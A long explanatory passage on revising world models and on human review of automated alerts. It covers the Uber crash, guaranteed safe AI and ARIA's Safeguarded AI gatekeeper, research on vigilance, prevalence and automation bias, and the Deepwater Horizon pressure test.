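A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows what can happen when a system gives too much weight to its latest reading. An Uber self-driving car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Jha and colleagues recount that its software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", switched between the two several times, and then classified her as a bicycle, as "unknown", and as a bicycle again. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it never predicted correctly where she was going. Jha and colleagues conclude that a model holds much more information than any one sensor reading, and that designers should be cautious about letting one reading change it drastically.

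A system can also fail to revise its model when it should. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) proposes a filter that uses the world model's uncertainty to reject unreliable sensor inputs. In simulations of driving and other tasks, the filter kept the system performing well when sensors failed in various ways. Those tests concern bad inputs, but when the world itself has changed, the surprising input may be accurate. A filter that rejected it would repeat the mistake of the power-grid software that deletes whichever reading has the largest residual.

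### Outcomes that come late, and outcomes that the response changes

The grid company can check a load forecast for six o'clock at six o'clock, but other predictions take much longer. Suppose the company also has a monitor that flags transformers likely to fail within 30 days. If the monitor makes one prediction a day and its accuracy suddenly drops, a CUSUM that needs 11 complete outcomes will not raise an alert until about day 41.

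A failure rate calculated from early outcomes can be wrong because failures are known before survivals. Suppose the monitoring system flags 100 transformers on the same day, and 10 will fail within the month, three of them in the first week. At the end of that week, the only completed cases are the three failures, so the failure rate among completed cases is 100%. Counting every transformer that is still running as a survivor gives 3%. The company can't know the true rate, 10%, until the month is over.

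A harder problem is that people act on the alerts. Suppose 40 of the 100 flagged transformers would have failed if left alone, but engineers reduce the load on all 100 and save 30 of those 40. The log shows 10 failures and 90 apparent false alarms, so the monitor's precision looks like 10% when it was 40%. Retraining the monitor on this log will teach it that heavily loaded transformers are fairly safe. It will then raise fewer alerts, engineers will step in less often, and more transformers will fail.

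Recording what the engineers did and the condition in which they found the transformer makes this bias easier to correct. Not responding to a random sample of alerts would give a cleaner comparison, but a company can't reasonably do that where a failure could hurt someone. The opposite bias is also possible. If crews inspect only the flagged transformers, they'll find worn parts only in those, and the log will seem to confirm that the monitor flagged the right ones.

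The surrounding world may adapt too. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that has completed a million test miles without a safety driver stepping in. Its record may stop being a good guide if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They argue that developers should assume such shifts will happen, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

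### An explanation that isn't on the list

In the substation example, the probability that the model is outdated stood at 84%. A meter further up the network, which measures the power going into both substations, might then show nothing unusual, even though all the extra load should have appeared there. If we assign this third reading a likelihood of 0.01 given a faulty meter and 0.001 given each of the other interpretations, the probability that the model is outdated falls only to 70%, still well ahead of the alternatives.

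The percentages have to add up to 100%, so they can't show that all four interpretations are wrong. A better warning is that the four together gave the third reading a chance of only about 1 in 800. An engineer who noticed this might think of a fifth interpretation, that an intruder is sending false readings from both substations. With a prior of 1 in 10,000 and likelihoods of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 for the three readings, the intruder interpretation has a posterior probability of 74%. A program with only the original four interpretations could never reach this conclusion, however much evidence arrived, because leaving an interpretation out is the same as giving it a prior of zero.

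People can add interpretations that the designers didn't think of and use information that isn't in the data, such as a telephone call or a planning notice for a new estate. They can also convince themselves of an explanation without enough evidence. The engineer chose the likelihoods for the intruder after seeing the readings, so a good fit is to be expected. The intruder explanation needs a test on new evidence, for example by sending someone to read the two meters on site.

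Using several models at once doesn't remove the difficulty, because the true state of the world may lie outside all of them, as it does with the intruder. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) would require the developers of a vehicle that uses several models to show sufficient confidence that the set includes the true state, and to show that the vehicle's actions are acceptably safe under every model.

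### Self-driving cars that predict their own sensor readings

Jha and colleagues propose a design for self-driving cars in which the system must decide explicitly whether a surprise calls for a change to its model. Most self-driving cars interpret each camera image and build a model of the road from the results. In this design, the car first uses its model to predict what the sensors will report. The model indicates roughly where the lane markings should be, for example, so the car can look for them there even if the paint has worn away. A small error leads to a small adjustment. A large error goes to a slower layer of software, which masks the error if it decides that a sensor has failed, and revises the model if it decides that the world has changed, perhaps because a pedestrian has stepped into the road.

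*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) develops the idea by separating a *local model* of what is around the car from a *domain model* of how such things behave. In its example, a vehicle that the car has been following vanishes. The slower layer hypothesizes that a white truck, hard to see against the clouds, has come between them. It adds the truck to the local model, directs the sensors to look for it, and can have the car change lanes as a precaution. The software can infer a truck that no sensor reported only because its domain model already includes trucks and the fact that they block the view.

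Bloomfield and Rushby want safety to depend on a simple backup built from conventional software, such as automatic emergency braking, rather than on this reasoning. The backup shouldn't rely on the AI's model of the road, because then it would be no help with a pedestrian who was missing from that model. They point to nuclear plants, which have an operating system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system as the last resort. Simple backups act crudely and may brake for no good reason, so the more sophisticated layers have to make such interventions rare.

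They also suggest recording minor violations, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian. If one car does this too often, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, something is probably wrong with the design or with the argument that it was safe. The record can help a mechanic handle one car and help the designers decide whether to revise the model.

Emergency braking and the nuclear protection systems in this scheme are in use. The two-layer perception system was still at an earlier stage in 2020, when Jha and colleagues described their paper as purely conceptual and said that a case study was under way. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) points out a weakness that Jha and colleagues also acknowledge, which is that some misperceptions cause no surprise. If the model doesn't include a pedestrian and the camera software misses her too, the prediction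 matches the observation. The 2022 paper adds that ambiguity and novelty should also trigger the slower layer.

### World models that people can audit

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of world models. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification. The check can be a mathematical proof, but a proof is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the running system to look for signs that the model is inaccurate. If it finds any, a backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Switching off the main controller isn't always an option, since a car on a motorway still needs steering.

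They also suggest approving a system for a limited period at a time. If a plan is proven safe according to the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then the plan is safe over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A shorter approval gives a stronger guarantee and an earlier opportunity to correct the model, but someone still has to establish ε.

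The largest attempt to build tools for this approach is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), by the programme's first director, describes a planned "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent act only within agreed limits. AI assistants would help experts write mathematical models of, say, a power grid. Every later proof would assume these models were true, so teams of people would have to audit them, and the modelling language would have to be readable by people. The tools would include version control, which records every change and lets people reverse it. While the system ran, the tools would compare incoming data with the model, especially the claims on which the safety proof depended. The plan also included a backup controller with stronger guarantees but poorer performance.

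One of its possible applications was keeping grid models up to date as households install rooftop solar panels, which is close to the substation's problem. There, an AI assistant might propose adding 400 heat pumps to the records. An engineer would compare the proposal with planning documents and approve it, and the verifier would recheck any proof that relied on the old load. If the heat pumps turned out not to exist, the engineer could restore the previous version. (This illustration is hypothetical.)

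The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay a specialist team to develop would probably arrive anyway. ARIA stopped choosing a team for that work and broadened its plans for the modelling and proof tools to cover areas such as software and hardware verification.

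By May 2026 the programme had a new director and a new thesis. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million intended for training AI models went to the tools instead. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before. The plan still includes human auditing, versioned models, run-time checks and backup controllers. Several AI agents could work on separate copies of a model, and if their changes conflicted, the software would identify the rule that the combined changes broke. The first applications are in cybersecurity.

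Ammann's thesis describes what the tools should do but doesn't report any results from them. The tool-building work was fully funded by then, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. As a precedent, she cites HACMS, an earlier American military programme in which mathematically verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. That is good evidence that verified software can work outside the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about verified models of the world, because a program's code can be inspected in full, unlike the customers of a power grid.

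The limits on human attention that apply to alerts may also apply to auditing. Ammann hopes a small team can supervise a much larger number of AI agents if the software directs the team's attention to hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. The programme would have to test whether people would catch the errors that matter. Stanford Law School also asks who approved the evidence for a model and who can stop its use, so the authority to approve a revision matters as well as the ability to audit one.

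### Keeping several theories in play

Even with audits and version control, the system has only one current model at a time. Yoshua Bengio has proposed an AI that would keep many theories of the world and give each a probability based on the data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which he co-wrote, uses the notation P(T | D) for the probability of theory T given data D. This is the same calculation as in the substation table, on a far larger scale. The aim is to avoid a common fault of machine learning, where a model is confident but wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

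At the substation, such a system would still consider the 12% chance of a network fault when deciding whether to send a crew, even after the probability of an outdated model reached 84%. New observations would shift these probabilities, so much of the revision would happen gradually rather than through one model replacing another at a single moment.

The exact calculation is usually impossible because there are too many theories. Bengio's approach would train a large neural network to estimate the probabilities and pick out plausible theories. More computing power should bring the estimates closer to the correct answer. Researchers could also favour theories that translate into ordinary language and back with little loss, so that people could inspect them. Dalrymple and colleagues cite working methods for parts of this, including networks that learn distributions over cause-and-effect models.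 A general AI system that reasons about the world in this way remains a proposal.

### Is the world too complicated to audit?

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to a version of the objection that no model people can read will capture enough of the world. They offer three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, and the safety guarantee will be weaker where the model is less reliable. Second, the AI systems that people worry about most are supposedly able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require sufficiently accurate models of the world to be possible. Third, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and with a world model, those assumptions are at least written down where others can challenge them.

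The third reply is the most convincing, because a written assumption gives a reviewer something to check when an alert arrives. The second shows less than it needs to, because an AI might predict the world very well using billions of numbers that no one can interpret, leaving auditors with nothing to read. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between accurate prediction and interpretability where a model has to cover human behaviour. The first reply works for uncertainty that someone has thought to include, but not for the intruder who was missing from the engineer's list.

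Bloomfield and Rushby are more sceptical and call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They prefer to assume that the AI's model will sometimes be wrong and to put simple, well-understood protection around it. Like supporters of the proposals, they want checks during operation and a backup that can take over. The two sides disagree mainly about how much confidence in the model can be justified. The 2024 Safeguarded AI thesis avoided the hardest cases by looking for first applications where scientists already understood the subject and could measure it well.

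Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what people might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case, without trying to predict which will happen. The grid company could require its equipment to cope with any number of heat pumps, from none to one in every house. The guarantee would then hold however many people bought them, although the equipment might cost much more. The guarantee still wouldn't cover a depot full of electric buses unless someone had listed that possibility.

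## Experiments on how people respond to alerts

Bayes' rule and the threshold formula describe a perfectly consistent reviewer. Psychologists have measured how people actually perform since the 1940s, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began testing how long radar operators could keep a good watch.

### Watching a quiet screen

Mackworth built a large clock face with a single pointer that jumped forward about once a second. At irregular intervals it made a double jump, and the participant had to press a button. A session typically lasted two hours. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that people detected fewer double jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

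*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of such experiments and plots results from three laboratories. Over an hour or two, detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. These declines are far gentler than the one Turan assumed for people who approve the actions of AI agents, where reliability dropped from 100% to 60% within 20 reviews. But deciding whether a command is dangerous takes more effort than noticing a double jump, so we can't infer from the clock test how steep the decline is for these reviewers.

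Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. People might get worse at telling signals from non-signals, start to demand more evidence before pressing the button, or stop looking for a while. In the 1960s, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people demanded more evidence, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that people got worse at telling signals from non-signals. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* compared how 99 young adults performed at the start and end of a visual task and found evidence of all three changes.

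Reviewing alerts is easier than the clock test in one respect, because an alert normally stays on the screen until someone deals with it. The test is closer to the job of watching a live display for problems the system hasn't flagged.

### Missing what is rare

Airport screeners and radiologists search still images, and they can miss targets because targets are rare, which is called the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, varied how often a search image contained a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images had one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts.

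Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They distinguished d′, which measures how well a person can tell targets from non-targets, from the *criterion*, c, which is how much evidence the person needs before saying that a target is there. The criterion serves the same function as a monitor's threshold.

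Rarity made people's criteria stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). It had no reliable effect on d′ (average difference 0.13, with an interval that included zero).

A hypothetical searcher with d′ = 3 illustrates how much a stricter criterion, c, can matter. The searcher misses a share of targets equal to the area under a standard normal curve below c − 1.5, and flags a share of harmless images equal to the area above c + 1.5.

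| Criterion (c) | Targets missed | Harmless images flagged | Mistakes per 10,000 images if 1% have targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% | 668 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.6% | 92 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 63 |

Moving c from 0 to 1 is enough to reproduce a rise in misses like the one Wolfe and colleagues found, with no change in the searcher's eyesight or skill. Becoming stricter makes sense if a miss matters no more than a false alarm. In that case, the last column shows that the searcher should be even stricter and miss half the targets. But a missed tumour or intrusion usually matters far more than a false alarm.

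Professionals seem to shift too, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professional searchers (radiologists and airport security officers). They also found that the shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. A reviewer who closes one alert after another as a false alarm gets similar feedback, but one who never learns the outcomes may shift less.

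The average of 1.8 is probably too high for many workplaces, partly because feedback there is slower. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. The two explanations are hard to separate because, as Klein and Feltmate point out about vigilance, someone who isn't paying attention reports neither real targets nor false ones, which can look partly like a stricter criterion in the data.

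### Alarms that are usually wrong

In those experiments people searched without help. When an alarm tells them where to look, they also have to decide whether to believe it.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten students responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of real alarms, so those who heard mostly false alarms ignored most alarms. Most of the others answered either all the alarms or none.

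Matching in this way wastes information, because someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms will catch only a quarter of the real events. With the intrusion monitor described earlier, where 0.94% of alerts are real, a reviewer who matched would open about ten alerts a day and find one intrusion every 11 days, even though every alert was worth checking on average. This estimate extrapolates far below the 25% that Bliss and colleagues tested, and a real reviewer would not pick alerts at random.

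People ignore fewer alarms if they can check them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants. When half or fewer of the alarms were real and participants couldn't check them, most participants left many unanswered. They ignored far fewer when they could check the underlying data, even if checking took effort, although the benefit depended on how busy they were with other tasks. Axelsson expected security officers to ignore an alarm that was usually false, even if they had time to investigate. These results suggest he was too pessimistic, at least where false alarms don't outnumber real ones by a hundred to one.

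In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of trusting an alarm: *compliance*, which is acting when it sounds, and *reliance*, which is not checking when it is silent. An engineer who sends out a crew because of an overload alert is complying, and one who doesn't check the meters all night because no alert has arrived is relying. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

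Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether compliance (responding when an alert sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well when none does) are independent. In the experiment, 32 students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated aid. Misses by the aid seemed to affect only reliance, as expected. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and they hurt overall performance more than misses did. One plausible reason is that the user notices every false alarm but may never find out about a miss.

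The threshold formula leaves out how false alarms affect the people responding to alerts. A lower threshold flags more real events, but the extra false alarms may make people slower to act on real alerts and more inclined to watch the raw data themselves.

### Is 70% the minimum?

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, collected 35 results from 20 studies and fitted a line relating each automated aid's reliability to how much it helped or hurt people's performance. In the fitted line, people did worse on average with an aid than without it when the aid's reliability was below about 70%.

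Using this as a design rule for monitors of rare events would be a mistake, because *reliability* here differs from precision. If half the cases contain a target, an aid that catches 70% of targets and wrongly flags 30% of non-targets has an overall accuracy and a precision of 70%. If 1 case in 10,000 contains a target, its accuracy is still 70%, but only about 1 alert in 4,300 is real. Similarly, the intrusion monitor classifies 99% of events correctly, yet more than 99% of its alerts are false.

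Later experiments found that people also made poor use of much better aids. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people whether an image had more blue or orange dots, sometimes with an aid that was right 93% of the time. With the aid, people performed well below what an ideal combination of its judgements and their own would have achieved. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, told 36 people looking for financial fraud either that their aid was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, or nothing about its reliability. Only those who believed it was 100% reliable followed it systematically.

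A perfectly rational person could benefit even from an aid that is 60% reliable, because any aid that is better than guessing contains some information. The 70% estimate describes how people used the aids in those 20 studies. It is decent evidence that a poor aid can be worse than none, but the reliability at which an aid starts to help will depend on how well people do without it and how busy they are.

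### Trusting the aid too much

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) showed the opposite problem. Students flew a simulated aircraft and monitored its gauges, which were always correct. Some also had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that alerted them to events and recommended actions.

When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Skitka and colleagues call these failures *errors of omission*. An *error of commission* is following a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. The students did this about 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the gauges in front of them. (Students without an aid had no recommendations to follow, so there is no equivalent figure for them.)

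In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that over-trust affects experts and beginners, individuals and teams, and that practice doesn't eliminate it. People are most likely to stop checking an automated task when other tasks compete for their attention. On this view, over-trust depends largely on where people direct their limited attention, which helps explain why telling them to be careful does little.

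In *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note that most research finds that people perform better overall with computer advice, even though the advice introduces new errors. An average improvement can therefore hide cases in which people would have done better alone.

The same reviewer can suffer from both alert fatigue and automation bias. After a month of false alerts about overloaded substations, an engineer may dismiss the next one unread and still assume that a substation with no alert is fine.

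### Checking the output of an AI

People who oversee AI also make mistakes in both directions, accepting wrong outputs and overruling correct ones. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey on both problems. Rieger and Manzey (2020) had already noted, when introducing two luggage-screening experiments, that people with a decision aid often do worse than the aid would alone.

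When an AI is usually right, an overseer who catches many of its errors can still make the final decisions less accurate by overruling correct outputs. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and its overseer catches half its errors but also overrules 10% of its correct outputs. The final decisions are then right only 88% of the time. To break even, the overseer would have to overrule no more than 2.6% of the correct outputs. This calculation counts all errors equally, but oversight may be worthwhile if the errors it catches are the dangerous ones.

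The evidence on whether explanations help overseers find errors is mixed. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports two experiments with professionals. Factory workers made 9,600 assessments of electronic products, and radiologists made 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays. Both groups did better with an AI that explained its outputs than with one that didn't. In the factory, the median error rate was five times lower with explanations.

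Other experiments found no such gain. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested people on three tasks with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments on choosing job candidates, with 1,403 students and human resources staff. Wrong advice made people's choices worse, and explanations did little to prevent this.

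The difference may be whether the explanation gives people something they can check. A factory worker can look at the part of a product the AI picks out and see whether it has a defect. Someone choosing a job candidate can see which facts the AI emphasised but cannot quickly test whether those facts predict good work.

Explaining where an AI tends to fail may also help. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, found that such explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI. For an alert reviewer, the equivalent might be a note that the load forecast is unreliable below −5°C.

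*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) studies what it calls the misinformation effect of explanations. The concern is that an AI can give correct advice with an incorrect explanation, and people who absorb the explanation may then do worse when they work without the AI. A reviewer who learned false reasons for correct alerts would find it harder to notice when the system's world model needed changing.

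Confidence displays have a similar record. *Effect of confidence and explanation on accuracy and trust calibration in AI-assisted decision making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports two experiments in which showing the AI's confidence helped people trust it more when it was likely to be right and less when it wasn't, but didn't improve their decisions. Knowing that the AI is unsure is useful only if the person knows something the AI doesn't. Confidence scores also don't reveal errors the AI makes with high confidence.

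Accountability has better support, although the main experiment is old. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) repeated their flight task and held some students accountable. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. An organisation copying this would have to give reviewers evidence to check, because accountability can't improve detection without it. The students had the gauges and the time to check them, but Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes hold overseers responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm.

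### Graded alerts

A graded alert indicates how likely a real event is, such as amber for possible and red for probable. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded and simple alerts while participants also did another task. With graded alerts, people trusted the system more, complied more often and performed better on both tasks. They did best when they could also check the alerts against the raw data.

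Bartlett and McCarley found no such advantage in their experiments with coloured dots, where people did about equally well whether the aid gave graded or yes-or-no advice. Their participants had only one task, though, so grading may help people choose which alerts to examine without making them much better at judging each one. That would still be valuable in a control room with a long queue of alerts.

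### Planting test cases

An organisation can also plant cases with known answers in a reviewer's work. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who detect it learn immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard must take more training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 real images, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 images with known targets and feedback raised the detection rate on the real ones. Scattering the extra images through the session worked as well as putting a block of 50, half of them with targets, in the middle.

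In later experiments, planted targets only helped people find targets of the same kind. A group of 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted targets were of each kind. When every planted target was a T, people got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os, and vice versa. Eye tracking of 32 students suggested that this happened because planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes. People were therefore less likely to overlook such a target completely, although they didn't inspect more of the image.

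In the final experiment, with 81 students, planted cases raised the overall detection rate from 68.7% to 74.4%. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the target that made up 80% of the planted cases. It rose from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other target, a difference that could have been due to chance. Planted cases helped even without feedback, probably because they made targets seem more common.

In a security centre, planted phishing attacks might therefore help reviewers notice phishing but not a dishonest employee copying files. The experiments also used many planted cases, which in the final one doubled the share of images with targets from 20% to 40%. In the intrusion example, raising the share of alerts that come from real or planted attacks from 0.9% to just 10% would take about 100 planted alerts a day, or ten hours of review. The centre would also have to keep the planted cases out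 of the data it uses to revise the model.

Becker and colleagues' simple letter searches produced almost no false alarms, so the experiments couldn't show whether planted cases would cause more false alarms in harder work. Earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that planted cases might. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven ways of improving detection. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms.

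Becker and colleagues list other failed attempts to reduce the prevalence effect by showing people which areas of an image they hadn't looked at, filming them, splitting the image in two, and making them wait before answering. Paying more for some targets helped in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, but rarity still had a stronger influence than reward.

### Breaks, rotation and second readers

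The case for rotating staff rests mainly on experiments with breaks. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the vigilance decrement. Feedback on performance could do the same, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Jenkins (1958) interrupted his participants for 30 seconds every five minutes. Their detection rates fell much less than those of uninterrupted participants, and their reaction times rose much less.

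A rotation that gives people a rest or a different kind of work should therefore help. It's less clear that moving someone from one alert queue to another would help much. Rotation also won't correct a stricter criterion if the new queue has equally few real events. The new reviewer also won't have seen earlier alerts that might show a pattern.

The evidence for adding a second reader, in theory a stronger remedy, is inconclusive, according to Becker and colleagues. One study of paired searchers found a smaller prevalence effect, and another found no benefit. Two readers, like two monitors, add little if they miss the same things, which may happen because both readers know that targets are rare.

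The evidence is less encouraging for automated aids. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely to miss events that the aid missed (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong advice (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced only errors of commission. An organisation with a second reader should probably have that person judge the case before seeing the alert or the first reader's verdict, although the study did not test that arrangement.

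### From the laboratory to the control room

Events are far more common in most of these experiments than at work. Becker and colleagues used targets in 10% or 20% of the real images, and most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected had a prevalence between 2% and 5%. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In the intrusion example, 1 event in 10,000 is real.

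The gap has a practical cause. Showing someone 50 targets at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 500,000 images and, at three seconds each, more than 400 hours. Larger drops in prevalence shifted people's criteria more, so the effect could be worse at work than in the laboratory. But slower feedback at work might make it milder, and few experiments have tested rates below 1%.

Sessions are also short. A student who ignores alarms for an hour is adjusting to their reliability, which may differ from the fatigue a nurse or analyst feels after a year of them. Most participants knew that their mistakes would not cause an aircraft to crash. High stakes might make professionals more careful, but they might equally make a busy person follow the computer because that's easier to defend afterwards.

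Finally, participants usually had to decide only whether a target or fault was present. They couldn't report that a string of similar false alarms seemed to have a common cause, and the experimenters didn't score them on whether they noticed one. The experiments therefore provide much more evidence about how people handle individual alerts than about whether they'd realise that the model producing the alerts was out of date.

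## Choosing between rival explanations: accident investigations and experiments

A reviewer can be sure a reading is odd and still be wrong about the cause. Two well-documented cases show how people settled on an explanation, and some experiments have tested whether people choose better when they have several explanations to compare.

### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon were preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. They had to replace much of the heavy drilling mud in the well with seawater. The weight of the mud had been holding back oil and gas, and once it was gone, only the cement at the bottom would hold them back. The crew, who worked for the rig's owner, Transocean, first ran a *negative pressure test*, which lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaks in. If the cement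 is sound, the pressure drops to zero and stays there.

They could read the pressure on the drill pipe or on the kill line, a narrower pipe. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), written for the national commission that investigated the disaster, compares the two to straws in the same glass of water, so their readings should have matched. (Pressures are in pounds per square inch, or psi. A car tyre is at about 32.)

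| Time | What happened | What a sealed well would do | What it implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:58 pm | Drill pipe pressure would not fall below 260 psi, then rose to 1,262 | Fall to zero and stay there | Something was entering the well from an unknown source |
| 5:26 pm | Pressure fell to zero, then rose to 773; about 15 barrels of water came out | Stay at zero; release three to five barrels | The cement had failed |
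| From 5:53 pm | Pressure fell to zero, then rose to 1,400 over 30 to 40 minutes | Stay at zero | The cement had failed |
| From 7:15 pm | Nothing came out of the kill line for 30 minutes, while the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 | Read zero on both | Something was probably blocking the kill line |

At about 5:10 pm the crew noticed fluid draining past a rubber seal that should have isolated the well, and they tightened it. Their first explanation, that the leak had caused the earlier readings, was reasonable because it could have accounted for them. But if the leak had been the only problem, the next test would have held at zero. According to the *Chief Counsel's Report*, the only explanation left at that point was that the cement had failed. The 1,400 psi was roughly what the reservoir would have produced with no cement in the well at all.

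The men in the drilling cabin recognized that 1,400 psi was a problem. According to three BP witnesses, Transocean's toolpusher, who supervised the drilling, attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above the seal pressed on it and raised the pressure underneath. He reportedly said that this happened all the time. He died in the explosion, and Transocean disputes the BP accounts. The commission's investigators found no evidence that the effect exists, and none of the experts they consulted believed that it does.

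By accepting the bladder effect, the group was revising its model. It had expected a sealed well to read zero, but now accepted that one could read 1,400. It made this change because of the crew's experience, without a test that could have disproved the new explanation.

The crew already had the readings for one check. Pressure from a bladder effect would have disappeared when they let fluid out, but a leaking reservoir would have pushed it back up, and the pressure had returned. The kill line was a second check. A bladder effect should have raised the pressure there too, because both pipes led into the same space. Under either explanation, the kill line's reading of zero suggested that it was blocked or closed, so half an hour without flow from it was hardly any evidence about the cement. The crew could have flushed the well, checked the valves and repeated the test. Both pipes would then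 have read zero if the cement was good, or about 1,400 psi if it had failed.

The blockage may have been leftover fluid, a thick mixture designed to plug cracks in rock, which BP had pumped into the well to avoid disposing of it as hazardous waste. The investigators could not be certain of this.

The final decision belonged to BP's well site leaders, the company's representatives on the rig, although the Transocean crew could stop any work they thought was unsafe. The investigators believe that everyone decided together, and that the wish for agreement probably obscured who was responsible. The leader on the night shift kept bringing up the 1,400 psi reading for so long that the crew found it funny. But according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016), he was watching for changes in pressure rather than its level, and took the steady reading as a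 sign that no gas was coming up. At around 8 pm he accepted the test. The crew carried on removing mud, and that night the well blew out and eleven men died.

Unlike the refinery operators at Milford Haven in 1994, who faced a flood of alarms, these men had a handful of readings and several hours to think about them. But nobody had calculated what to expect. The final written procedure listed the test without criteria for passing it or a plan in case it failed. One well site leader later admitted that they hadn't discussed what to do if it failed.

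### Two people who might have caught it

Shortly before 9 pm, the night leader spoke by phone with a BP engineer in Houston, who could see the well's data on his screen. According to notes of an interview that July, the engineer recalled saying that a properly set-up test couldn't show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. He suggested trapped pressure or a wrongly set valve as the cause. The leader replied that he was fully satisfied, and the engineer let it go because he thought he didn't have the full context.

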